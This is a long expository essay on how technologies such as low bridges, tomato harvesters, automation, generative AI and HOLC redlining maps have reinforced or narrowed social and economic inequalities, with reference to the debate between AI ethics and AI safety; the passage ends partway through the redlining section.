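# Inequalities that technologies reinforce, and whether they should shape the debate about AI risk

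## What does it mean for a technology to reinforce an inequality?

Historians, economists and sociologists have long studied how new technologies affect inequality in societies that are already unequal. Their cases include factory machines that deprived skilled workers of bargaining power, lending rules that cut whole neighbourhoods off from credit, and registers that helped governments control part of their own population. Technologies do not always reinforce inequality. Cheap printing and the mobile phone brought books and telephones to people who had gone without them. Much of the research tries to work out who gained from a given technology, who lost, and how much of the change the technology caused.

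Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived public debate about how technologies reinforce inequality. Employers, lenders and government agencies use AI systems to make or help make decisions about people, and many social scientists expect those systems to widen gaps that earlier technologies had widened. Other researchers worry more about a catastrophe that very capable AI might cause. People disagree about whether the first concern should influence the second, and they draw on older ideas about inequality and machines.

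A technology reinforces an inequality when an existing gap becomes wider, or harder to close, than it would have been without the technology. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so historical cases seldom show conclusively whether a technology had this effect. A gap can also widen without anyone becoming poorer. If a machine raises farmers' incomes by half on large farms and by a tenth on small ones, both groups are better off, but the gap between them grows.

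### A gap without a villain

A structural inequity is a lasting gap between social groups that laws, institutions, markets and habits produce together. It can persist without anyone intending it. Calling a gap a structural inequity does not imply that it is wrong. Structural injustice is the political theorist Iris Marion Young's term for a structural inequity that wrongly exposes some groups to domination or deprivation while others benefit.

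Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, explained the idea through an invented tenant called Sandy. Sandy is a white single mother of two who rents a flat in a run-down building, which a developer has bought and plans to convert into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and already spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. The few flats near the mall cost too much, and most of the suburban flats she can afford are on the far side of the city, so she buys a car with money she had hoped to spend on rent. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a small flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, where she will sleep in the living room. She then learns that she must deposit three months' rent. Her savings have gone on the car, so she now faces homelessness.

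Nobody in the story has treated Sandy badly. The letting agent goes out of his way to help her, and landlords normally ask for the deposit. Sandy is white, so racial discrimination does not explain her trouble either. Young traced Sandy's trouble to the ordinary conduct of many people, including home buyers, mortgage lenders, developers, land-use regulators and transport planners, most of whom will never hear of Sandy. She also denied that it was bad luck, since anyone could predict that a prosperous city with little non-profit housing will have too few decent cheap homes. Young largely assumed that this amounts to an injustice, and readers who think that markets can produce misfortune but not injustice will disagree.

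Courts look for whoever caused a harm and hold that person liable, and most people instinctively do the same. In Sandy's case there is no such person, and Young thought that people then tend to treat the harm as misfortune and do nothing about it. She argued instead that everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a political responsibility to work together to change it.

Maeve McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, accepted the core of this account but thought that it let powerful people off too lightly. She divided structural injustice into kinds according to what such people know and can do:

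- It is pure when the harm is unintended and unforeseeable and nobody has the capacity to put it right.
- It is avoidable when the harm is foreseeable and somebody could put it right but fails to.
- It is deliberate when powerful agents profit from the harm and act to keep it going. Her example is clothing multinationals that lobby and set industry standards in ways that keep factory labour cheap.

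McKeown doubts that any pure cases exist, though she thinks climate change might be one. She considers housing injustice avoidable. She draws on Matthew Desmond's study of eviction in Milwaukee, which notes that in US housing courts 90 per cent of landlords have lawyers and 90 per cent of tenants do not. A programme that gave families legal aid in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases. When such a modest measure works that well, it is hard to argue that governments are powerless to prevent evictions.

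Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown never defines the injustice and says too little about what intention is, although her deliberate category depends on it. Jude Browne (2024), in *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice*, defends a stricter reading of Young, on which a harm is structural only if nobody can trace it to a culprit. McKeown's division is probably more useful than Browne's reading for studying technology, because it allows a harm to change category. A firm may sell a scoring system without knowing that it treats two groups differently. Once an outside test has revealed the difference and the firm can fix it, the harm is avoidable, even if it wasn't before.

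### Winner's two claims

In Young's account, roads and railway lines are only part of the background. Planners laid them down long ago, and they now limit where people can live and work. The political theorist Langdon Winner had asked in 1980 whether the objects themselves deserve more attention. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he called half right the usual view among social scientists, that people have politics and things do not, so anyone who wants to understand a machine's effects should study the society around it. This view guards against the idea that technology develops by itself and makes society change with it, but taken literally, it implies that the machine's features make no difference.

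Langdon Winner made two claims in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" The first is that the invention, design or arrangement of a device can settle an issue in a community, much as a law would. The second, which he considered more troubling, is that some technologies require particular forms of power and authority, or are at least much more compatible with those forms than with others.

One example is the parkways of Long Island, the landscaped roads that lead from New York City towards the ocean beaches. About two hundred overpasses cross them, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, had ordered the bridges built low so that twelve-foot buses could not pass. White car owners could then drive to Jones Beach, Moses's public park, while poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on public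 transport, could not easily get there. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner took this account from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*.

In the next case, Cyrus McCormick II added pneumatic moulding machines to the foundry of his Chicago reaper works in the mid-1880s, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled men could run them, but the castings were worse and cost more than before, and the company gave the machines up after three years. The historian Robert Ozanne, on whom Winner relied, attributed the purchase to McCormick's fight with the National Union of Iron Molders, since efficiency could not explain it. The skilled men the machines replaced were the union's local organisers, and there is direct evidence of motive, because McCormick wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". By the time the company abandoned the machines, the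 union was gone. However, the politics lay more in the decision to buy the machines than in their design, since in a foundry without a union they would simply have made poor castings.

Winner's last case is the mechanical tomato harvester, which favoured large growers without anyone plotting that result. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts tomato plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it electronically. Plant breeders supplied tomatoes that were tough enough to survive the machine but less tasty. The harvester saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000, which only a large grower could justify. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while total output rose. Winner cites an estimate that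 mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs in the industry by the late 1970s.

A legal aid organisation, California Rural Legal Assistance, sued the university, alleging that it had spent public money on research that helped a handful of private interests at the expense of farm workers and small farmers. The university replied that on this reasoning it would have to give up all research with any practical use. Even William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy and supplied the figures on growers and jobs, concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner argued that agricultural research at public universities had favoured large farms for decades, so it naturally produced a machine suited to them. He offered no comparison with a crop that stayed hand-picked, and some small growers would surely have left the business anyway. Still, the machine's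 price and size show fairly clearly how the gains went to farmers who were already ahead.

### The dispute over the bridges

The Long Island story is by far the most famous of the three and also the weakest. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges found that it rested on two conversations Caro had decades after the event. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges, measured one with a yardstick and drawn his own conclusion. Joerges knew of no earlier source for the motive.

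His more damaging point is that Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses off the parkways. American parkways routinely barred buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles, and Joerges found only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Engineers who corresponded with Joerges added that higher bridges would have cost a great deal for no purpose. Ordinary roads also crossed the island, so the parkways were never the only way to the sea. Joerges was not defending Moses, whom he called an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a "structural racist".

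Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied in the same journal. They objected that Joerges, too, wrote as if someone could establish what Moses really intended. Rather than defend Winner's version, they proposed to treat the tale as "a form of urban legend", which people will keep retelling whatever the evidence. In their view, technologies both have and do not have politics, depending on who is describing them and for what purpose. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, answered that he had never claimed his account was definitive, and predicted that citations of the story would decline. So far, Woolgar and Cooper have been right that the retelling would continue. *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (2024) still presents the low underpasses as fact, and moves them to the 1950s. Their reply helps less with the larger question, because a bridge has a measurable height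 that does not depend on how anyone describes it.

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell who had doubted the story, compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. History News Network's *Fact Check* reports that Moses's were substantially lower and that Campanella concluded Shapiro had probably told the truth. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the eastbound average as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. The difference counts against Joerges's statement that Moses did nothing unusual. The Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson still maintains that Caro was wrong, and cites the landscape architect in charge of the bridge designs, who attributed the height to cost.

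The bridges were unusually low, for uncertain reasons, but their effect was probably small. Buses were already banned from the roads beneath them and reached the beach by other routes. North Shore Bus Co.'s *Jones Beach State Park* (1937), a timetable for that summer, lists services from Flushing, Mineola, Hempstead and elsewhere. Getting there was still harder without a car. Caro, relying on Shapiro, wrote that buses had to take slow local roads and that black groups struggled to get the permits that buses needed to enter state parks. Moses reported in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was keeping low-income families away. Access was unequal, but the ban on buses, the permits, the fare and the missing railway line explain more of that inequality than the low bridges do.

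Joerges concluded from the case that what matters about a built thing is who has the right to use it, and that its physical form hardly ever decides anything important. That goes too far, because a wheelchair user may have every legal right to enter a town hall and still be unable to climb the steps. Winner had pointed out that buses, pavements and buildings in the United States shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly through long neglect rather than any plan to exclude them. His first claim is stronger without the bridge example, because the examples of the steps and the harvester do not depend on anyone having a secret motive.

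### Technologies that favour a form of authority

Winner's second claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a technology cannot work unless people organise themselves in a certain way. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need obedience to a central authority even after a socialist revolution. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb, which needs a closed, rigid chain of command in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. In the weak version, a technology merely suits one arrangement better than others. Advocates of solar power said that it suited local control but did not claim that it guaranteed such control.

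Winner also distinguished conditions inside a technical system from its effects on the society outside, though those conditions can spread outward. If reactors ran on plutonium, for example, governments would fear its theft, which would make background checks, wiretapping and covert surveillance seem reasonable for ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. Winner conceded that such requirements are never absolute, since a ship that may need a captain at sea needs only a caretaker in dock.

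The distinction changes what people can do about an inequality. If a technology is flexible, a different design or owner might spare the people it would disadvantage, but if it is inflexible, the only real choice is whether to adopt it. People who disagree about a technology often disagree about how flexible it is, and Winner thought that the same system could have both flexible and inflexible parts.

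### Four routes from a technology to a wider gap

The cases so far, along with many later ones, suggest that a technology can reinforce an existing gap in four ways: through design choices, records that carry past treatment forward, unequal ownership and access, and decisions that affect the data collected next. A single technology can do this in several ways at once.

Design choices determine in advance whom something will serve. The steps of a town hall are one such choice. Another was adding electronic sorters to the existing tomato harvester, which Winner thought changed the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming again. These choices are easiest to change at the start, and the freedom to change them is largely gone once people have bought the equipment and formed habits around it.

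Records can reinforce an inequality by carrying a past decision about a person into later ones. A court orders an eviction, a public register stores it, and a landlord who consults the register years later turns the tenant away, without necessarily disliking anybody. Desmond, whom McKeown quotes, observes that American governments record and publicise evictions as a service to landlords and debt collectors. If the first decision was unfair, or fell mainly on one group, people who use the record later repeat the unfairness, though they had no part in the decision and may not know it was unfair. Redlining maps are a well-known example. They marked whole neighbourhoods as places to refuse or restrict credit, on racial grounds.

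Who benefits from a technology depends on who owns it and who has access to it. The harvester would have cut costs on a small farm's tomatoes too, but a small farm did not grow enough of them to spread out the $50,000 price. The owner of the McCormick works could afford to run a bad machine for three years to win a dispute, and the moulders had no say in the purchase. Even a machine that works perfectly can widen a gap if only one side can buy it.

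Feedback occurs when a decision helps to produce the evidence for the next one. Young described an example that involves no computer. People believe that suburbs are safer and more comfortable than city centres, so they move there, and good schools and shops follow. The city neighbourhoods they leave lose residents and money and become less safe, as everyone had expected, so the next family that looks at the facts decides to move too. A hiring program can do the same thing faster. Suppose that it rejects applicants from one district because few people from there have succeeded at the firm. The firm never learns how those applicants would have performed, and next year its records still show few successful employees from the district. Unlike the eviction register, where an old record may be accurate but out of date, a feedback loop keeps producing new evidence that seems to support the decision,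 so deleting the old data will not solve the problem for long.

### The terms of the argument about AI

In discussions of AI, catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or the world, such as mass death or the lasting loss of human control over AI. Existential risk is the part of this that covers human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but not in itself an existential one.

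AI ethics is research and advocacy centred on the harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination and decisions nobody is accountable for. AI safety is research and advocacy centred on AI systems, especially very capable ones, that are misaligned (pursuing aims their makers did not intend), misused or out of control. These labels are rough. Many people worry about both discrimination and catastrophe, and many researchers fit neither label. For example, someone who studies how to test a model before release, or what a company must disclose about it, may be useful to both camps without belonging to either.

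Even so, the two camps disagree, partly because many people in AI ethics believe that warnings of catastrophe draw attention, money and regulation away from harms that are already happening, mostly to people with little power. Many people in AI safety reply that preventing a catastrophe deserves priority because it could harm everyone, including people with little power, and might leave nobody able to repair the damage.

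## Who gained and who lost when machines took over work?

The longest-running argument about machines and inequality is about work, and much of it goes back to the British industrial revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described it in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845.

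On Allen's figures, the owners of capital took most of the gain. Profits grew from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth, while the workers' share fell from about 60 per cent to about half. Allen explained the pause in wage growth and its end through investment. In his account, new machinery made capital more valuable, so profits rose, and capitalists invested part of those profits in more machinery. After the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with output.

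### How much of a pause was there?

The estimated rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 depends heavily on whose series one uses. Charles Feinstein's index gives the 12 per cent figure, and Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18 per cent. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35 per cent. Gregory Clark estimates 46.5 per cent, which would mean that there was no pause.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compared Allen's wage figures with newer estimates of national output. Output per worker and real wages both grew slowly between 1770 and 1820, by about 16 per cent and 12 per cent. The gap between them widened after 1820 but had narrowed again by 1850. Crafts also recalculated Allen's figure of 46 per cent using Allen's own method and got 39 per cent.

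Crafts's larger objection concerns the workers' share of national income. Wages adjusted for the price of what workers bought, which was largely food, show what they could afford. But calculating their share of output requires adjusting wages for the price of what the country produced, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Allen lacked the data to do this. When Crafts did it, he found that the workers' share rose slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44 per cent. The share going to profits still grew, but at the expense of landlords.

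Crafts added that such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. This makes it hard to blame machines for the slow growth of the average wage. The pause in living standards probably did happen, though it was milder than Allen first described. It is much less certain that machinery shifted income from workers to capitalists across the whole economy.

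### The handloom weavers

The evidence is much clearer for one large group, the cotton weavers who worked at home on handlooms, whom Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) study in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Machines helped these weavers at first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn increased the demand for weaving, and the last two decades of the century became a golden age for weavers. Many former spinners became weavers themselves.

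Handloom weavers' pay then collapsed, from about 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, a fall of more than half after allowing for prices. Workers in cotton factories earned about 120 pence throughout, so weavers went from earning double the factory wage to earning less. There were still 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, because other industries offered few openings and many weavers hated the idea of the factory, where the owner decided when they worked, ate and talked. The factories preferred to hire women and children, who cost less and were easier to control.

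Overcrowding probably started the collapse in handloom weavers' pay, and the power loom then prevented a recovery. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse to the power loom, but by their own figures Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, against some 212,000 handloom weavers, and pay had been falling since about 1800. The trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and people kept entering it.

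The mills also depended on enslaved people, who appear in none of these wage series. They grew much of the American cotton crop, which rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson criticise economic historians who describe this growth as a success of supply without mentioning that slavery became more intense or that slaveholders forced enslaved people to move across the Deep South. Judged by its effects on enslaved people, mechanised spinning widened a far larger gap than the one between weavers and mill owners.

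Acemoglu and Johnson explain the eventual rise in British wages by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. A machine that replaces nine workers out of ten greatly raises average productivity, the output per remaining worker. But what an employer will pay depends on marginal productivity, the output one more worker would add, which the machine may leave unchanged or lower. They argue that wages recovered when technology created new tasks for people. The railways did so from the 1830s, and after about 1850 manufacturers needed more people in design, repair and clerical work.

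Workers also needed enough power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining collectively. Later generations had wider voting rights and stronger unions. But in Allen's account, investment would have raised wages without any political change. Investment, new tasks, votes and unions all grew during the same decades, so the British case alone can't show which mattered most.

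### The task model

Since 1980 the United States has had its own period of growing output and uneven pay. Wages rose for people with postgraduate degrees, while men who had not finished high school earned about 15 per cent less in real terms by the late 2010s than in 1980. Many economists attributed this to computers making educated workers more productive. However, that should also raise everyone else's pay at least a little, so it cannot easily explain why some wages fell.

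Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, proposed a different explanation. They treat production as a long list of tasks. Making and selling a shirt, for instance, involves designing, spinning, weaving, dyeing, transporting and selling. Each task goes to whichever group of workers or machine can do it most cheaply. A navigation device helps a driver do a task better, whereas automation takes the task away from the worker. Task displacement is a group of workers' loss of tasks to machines.

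In the simplest version of the model, automation changes the pay of a group *g* as follows:

*change in log real wage of g = (1/λ) × change in log output − (1/λ) × task displacement of g*

The number λ measures how easily producers can replace one task with another. The first term is a gain that every group shares, because automation lowers costs and raises output, and the second is a loss that falls only on the group whose tasks were automated. If a machine is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, the shared gain is tiny and the displaced group's pay can fall outright.

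To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the country. They then calculated each group's task displacement by multiplying three quantities for each of 49 industries and adding up the results:

- the share of the group's wages that came from that industry in 1980;
- how concentrated the group was in the industry's routine jobs, compared with the industry's workers as a whole;
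- the percentage fall in the share of the industry's income going to workers that they could attribute to automation, which they estimated from its use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery.

Suppose a group earned half its wages in car making and half in an industry with no automation. In car making, the group was 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as car workers generally, and automation cut the workers' share of income by 20 per cent. The group's task displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 20 per cent, or 15 per cent.

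Acemoglu and Restrepo compared this measure with the change in each group's real hourly pay between 1980 and 2016. Each extra percentage point of displacement went with a relative fall in pay of about 1.6 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent after allowing for education, sex and how different industries had fared. Pay in the invented group would have fallen by roughly 20 to 24 per cent relative to a group with no displacement. For white American-born men aged 26 to 35 without a high-school diploma, displacement was 25 per cent, which implies a relative loss of about 40 per cent on the larger estimate. Real wages fell by 12 per cent in the fifth of groups with the most displacement and rose by about 26 per cent in the least exposed groups.

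Differences in task displacement account for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure over these decades. This figure covers only differences in pay between the 500 groups, not inequality within a group or the growth of fortunes made from property or shares. It also doesn't show whether the average worker gained, because comparing groups leaves out any benefit they all shared. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added the indirect effects, including displaced workers competing for other people's jobs, automation explained about half of the changes. They found that it had cut the real pay of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8 per cent and raised the productivity of the whole economy by only 3.4 per cent in 36 years.

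### Challenges to the estimate

Industries did not adopt automation at random, so the causal claim depends on ruling out other explanations. Acemoglu and Restrepo ruled out several. The groups that automation would later displace were not already in decline, since their wages grew about as fast as everyone else's between 1950 and 1980. The estimated effect of automation also hardly changed when they controlled for Chinese imports, the decline of unions and the market power of large firms.

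Critics with quite different politics are not persuaded that automation explains American wage trends. Mishel (2022), in *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression*, argues that automation explains these trends only weakly since 1979, and that there is no basis for considering it a significant factor since the mid-1990s. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that opposes limits on automation, points out that wages began to diverge around 1981, when the Reagan administration took office and unions weakened. It also blames low-skilled immigration and a stagnant minimum wage.

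The statistical controls only partly address this. Employers often choose machines with their workforce's bargaining power in mind. In McCormick's foundry, the new machines and the defeat of the union were a single event, so controlling for union membership could not have separated their effects. If weak unions encouraged American firms to automate, the model would attribute the whole effect to automation.

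Firm size causes a related difficulty. Mileni Munari shows in a theoretical model that larger firms automate more because they can spread the fixed cost of automating over more output, as large tomato growers could with the harvester. So anything that makes a firm grow, such as a surge in demand, may change both its pay and its use of machines. This problem is most serious for studies that compare firms, but it can also arise in comparisons between industries.

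Estimates for Europe vary widely. IBS (2023), a Polish research institute, estimated how far automation had raised inequality of household income between 2006 and 2018. In every country studied, the effect was below 1.5 per cent of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Palomino and Rodríguez calculated that the Gini index for Spain would have been 21.5 per cent lower without task displacement between 2000 and 2019. The Spanish study looked at wages and a broad range of technologies, while IBS looked at disposable household income and industrial robots. Taxes, benefits and a partner's earnings can absorb much of a fall in one person's pay, so automation may damage a worker's career without noticeably raising national inequality of household income.

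Automation doesn't always widen the gap between men and women. In *The Impact of ICT and Robots on Labour Market Outcomes*, Albinowski and Lewandowski (2022) studied 14 European countries between 2010 and 2018, using a statistical method designed to isolate cause and effect. Computers and robots increased the share of young and prime-aged women in employment and reduced the share of older women and prime-aged men. Older women who did mental rather than manual work did especially badly.

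In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms tend to automate jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. This deepens the displaced group's losses, but it also brings the wages of its better-paid members closer to the rest. Automation can therefore widen the pay gap between groups while narrowing it within one of them.

### The telephone operators and the women who came after them

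The effects of a single technology are easier to identify when it arrives on a known date. In the early twentieth century, telephone operators in the United States connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Operators were nearly all young, white, American-born women, and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced most local operators in more than half of the network with mechanical switches and dial telephones, one city at a time. Worcester, Massachusetts, changed over in June 1930, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town, did not change over until March 1939.

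Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to estimate the effects of the switches. They followed individual women from one census to the next, using family-tree records to find those who had changed their names when they married. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, and cities that had changed over with cities that had not.

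Automation hurt existing operators, particularly the older ones. Ten years later, women who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than their counterparts in other cities. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, automation raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. Few had moved to other telephone work.

The next cohort fared much better. In the cities that changed over, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. This removed nearly 2 per cent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, but their employment rate did not fall. More became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed them before, and others took lower-paid work in places such as restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages fell, though wage data for the period are limited.

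This is among the best causal evidence on how a local economy adjusts to automation. However, the estimate for the next cohort is too imprecise to rule out a small loss of employment, and recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand. A local economy can adjust to a new machine within a generation without compensating the people who were doing the job when it arrived.

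### When machines spread and gaps narrowed

American wages became more equal during the era of the dial telephone. Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo, in *The Great Compression* (1992), described how pay differences by education and occupation shrank sharply in the 1940s and stayed relatively small for decades. They credited wartime wage controls and strong demand for less-skilled labour, followed by a growing supply of educated workers. Factories and offices kept buying machines in those years. Wages grew by around 50 per cent between 1950 and 1980 for all 500 groups in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data.

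The longer record is also mixed. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, divided four centuries of British and American history into four phases, and output per worker grew in all of them. Average real wages rose from 1620 to 1770 and from 1840 to the 1970s. From 1770 to 1840 and again after 1970, they were flat and wage inequality grew. Technical progress alone cannot explain why workers shared the gains in some periods but not others. The narrowing of inequality in the mid-twentieth century is the best evidence against the claim that machines inevitably favour those already ahead, although it depended on a world war and a great expansion of schooling as well as new kinds of work.

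### AI in offices and call centres

Some of the first good evidence on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, also pointed towards narrower gaps. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least experienced and least skilled improved by roughly 30 per cent, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

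The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, and passed some of the best agents' technique to beginners. This is causal evidence about productivity within one firm, but it doesn't show whether beginners' pay rose or how many agents the firm would want once each could do more. A tool could make workers in an occupation more equal even as the occupation employs fewer people.

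In the American data, the clearest divide is by age. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), examined payroll records covering millions of workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, even after allowing for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This pattern suggests that AI reduced young workers' employment but doesn't prove it, because employers did not adopt AI at random. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) compared Danish workers' records from before and after AI chatbots spread and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Their records end in 2024, however, when AI systems were much weaker than those employers can now buy.

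Dial switching hurt women already working as telephone operators, while the next cohort found other work. If AI is responsible for the American pattern, its effect so far has been the reverse. The payroll records suggest that established workers are keeping their jobs and newcomers are failing to get them. This could do lasting damage to a generation, and it would favour people who already have experience, savings and contacts.

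AI may affect different groups from those that earlier automation hit. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2023 that 27 per cent of US workers with a degree were in the jobs most exposed to AI, against 12 per cent of those with only a high-school diploma. Women were somewhat more exposed than men, at 21 per cent against 17. Asian and white workers, at 24 and 20 per cent, were more exposed than black and Hispanic workers, at 15 and 13. Exposure means only that AI might affect a worker's tasks, so an exposed worker may gain from its help or lose the job to it. The figures give little support to the prediction that AI will widen every existing pay gap, though a black graduate looking for a first office job may still have fewer alternatives than a white one.

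### Data labellers and software managers

AI has also created new work, much of it poorly paid. Developers need people to label images, rate answers and mark harmful text so that a system can learn to recognise it, and they often hire them through contractors in poorer countries. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that Kenyan workers for the contractor Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling text for OpenAI, some of it describing child abuse and torture. Under the contracts, OpenAI was to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the contract price also covered its other costs.

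Such pay was not unusual for Nairobi, and some labellers may have had no better offer, so the job could raise a worker's income and still give most of its value to companies abroad. Several workers told Perrigo that the material had done them lasting psychological harm. His reporting covers one contract from 2021 and 2022 and cannot show what labellers generally earn, but the division of gains it describes resembles the one between the weavers and the merchants who supplied their yarn.

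Software can also change a job without eliminating it. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that AI makes it cheaper to monitor employees minute by minute, which weakens their bargaining power even if their output rises. They compare this with the move from home looms to factories, where workers lost part of their income and control over their day.

Ride-hailing apps also set the pay for each trip. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain, using data the drivers had requested from the company. After Uber introduced more variable pricing in 2023, most of these drivers earned less per hour, and the company's typical share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent. The drivers were volunteers, and because the study compares the periods before and after the change, other changes in the market may explain part of the fall in earnings. Until the drivers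 pooled their records, they had no comparable way to see how the app priced trips.

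## Did lending maps and credit scores lock in racial gaps?

Many American families hold most of their wealth in a home, and few can buy one without a loan, so lenders influence which families build wealth. Since the 1930s, lenders have had two technologies to help them choose borrowers: maps that graded neighbourhoods and scores that grade individuals. The gap in home ownership between white and black Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960, according to a press release from a group that litigates for borrowers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Economists and historians disagree about how much the maps and scores contributed to such gaps.

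### How federal agents graded neighbourhoods

During the Great Depression, roughly 40 per cent of American home borrowers fell behind on their payments. In 1933 Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a temporary agency that bought troubled home loans from lenders and refinanced them on easier terms. By June 1936 it had refinanced about a million mortgages. This lending gave the agency a large stake in American house values, and between 1935 and 1940 its officials surveyed more than 200 cities and drew a colour-coded map of lending risk for each.

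Field agents consulted local estate agents, appraisers and lenders. For each neighbourhood they recorded the age and condition of the houses, the transport and other amenities, and the income, race and ethnic origin of the residents. They then chose one of four grades:

- A (green) was for new, well-planned areas where lenders would offer their largest loans, up to 75 or 80 per cent of a house's value.
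- B (blue) was for areas with no room left to build, which the forms compared to a 1935 car, "still good" but no longer the latest model.
- C (yellow) was for ageing areas with poor maintenance, weak transport or "infiltration of a lower grade population".
- D (red) was for areas where the changes under way in C areas had already happened. Some lenders refused to lend there at all.

The race of an area's residents could decide its grade. One agent wrote that an area of Tacoma, Washington, might have earned a low yellow grade if black and "low class Foreign" families had not lived there. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 95 per cent of black homeowners in the large northern cities it examined lived in D zones, which were coloured red. But 92 per cent of the homeowners in those zones were white, so a policy against red areas would also have hurt many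 poor white families.

### Did the maps cause the gaps?

The historian Kenneth Jackson found the HOLC maps in the National Archives in the late 1970s. He argued that government agencies and private lenders had used them to deny credit, and this became the standard account of redlining. The HOLC can't have used the maps to choose its borrowers, because it had made about 90 per cent of its loans before the survey began. It had also lent to black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. The maps could only have done harm through other lenders or through the Federal Housing Administration, which Congress set up in 1934 to insure private mortgages against default.

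Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2017), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, looked for that harm by comparing people who lived within a few city blocks of each other, on opposite sides of a border between grades. Such neighbours have much the same access to jobs and transport, so a gap that opened between them after the 1930s might be due to the grade. However, the agents had not placed the borders at random. The lower-graded side was often already poorer and falling further behind, so the gap might have grown without any map.

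Aaronson and his co-authors dealt with this in two ways. They compared the real borders with other lines that did not separate two grades, weighted so that racial makeup and housing on either side had changed in almost the same way before the maps were drawn. They also looked separately at borders that seemed to have little reason to exist, such as a line an agent may have drawn just to close off a shape. The two sides of these borders had not differed before the maps.

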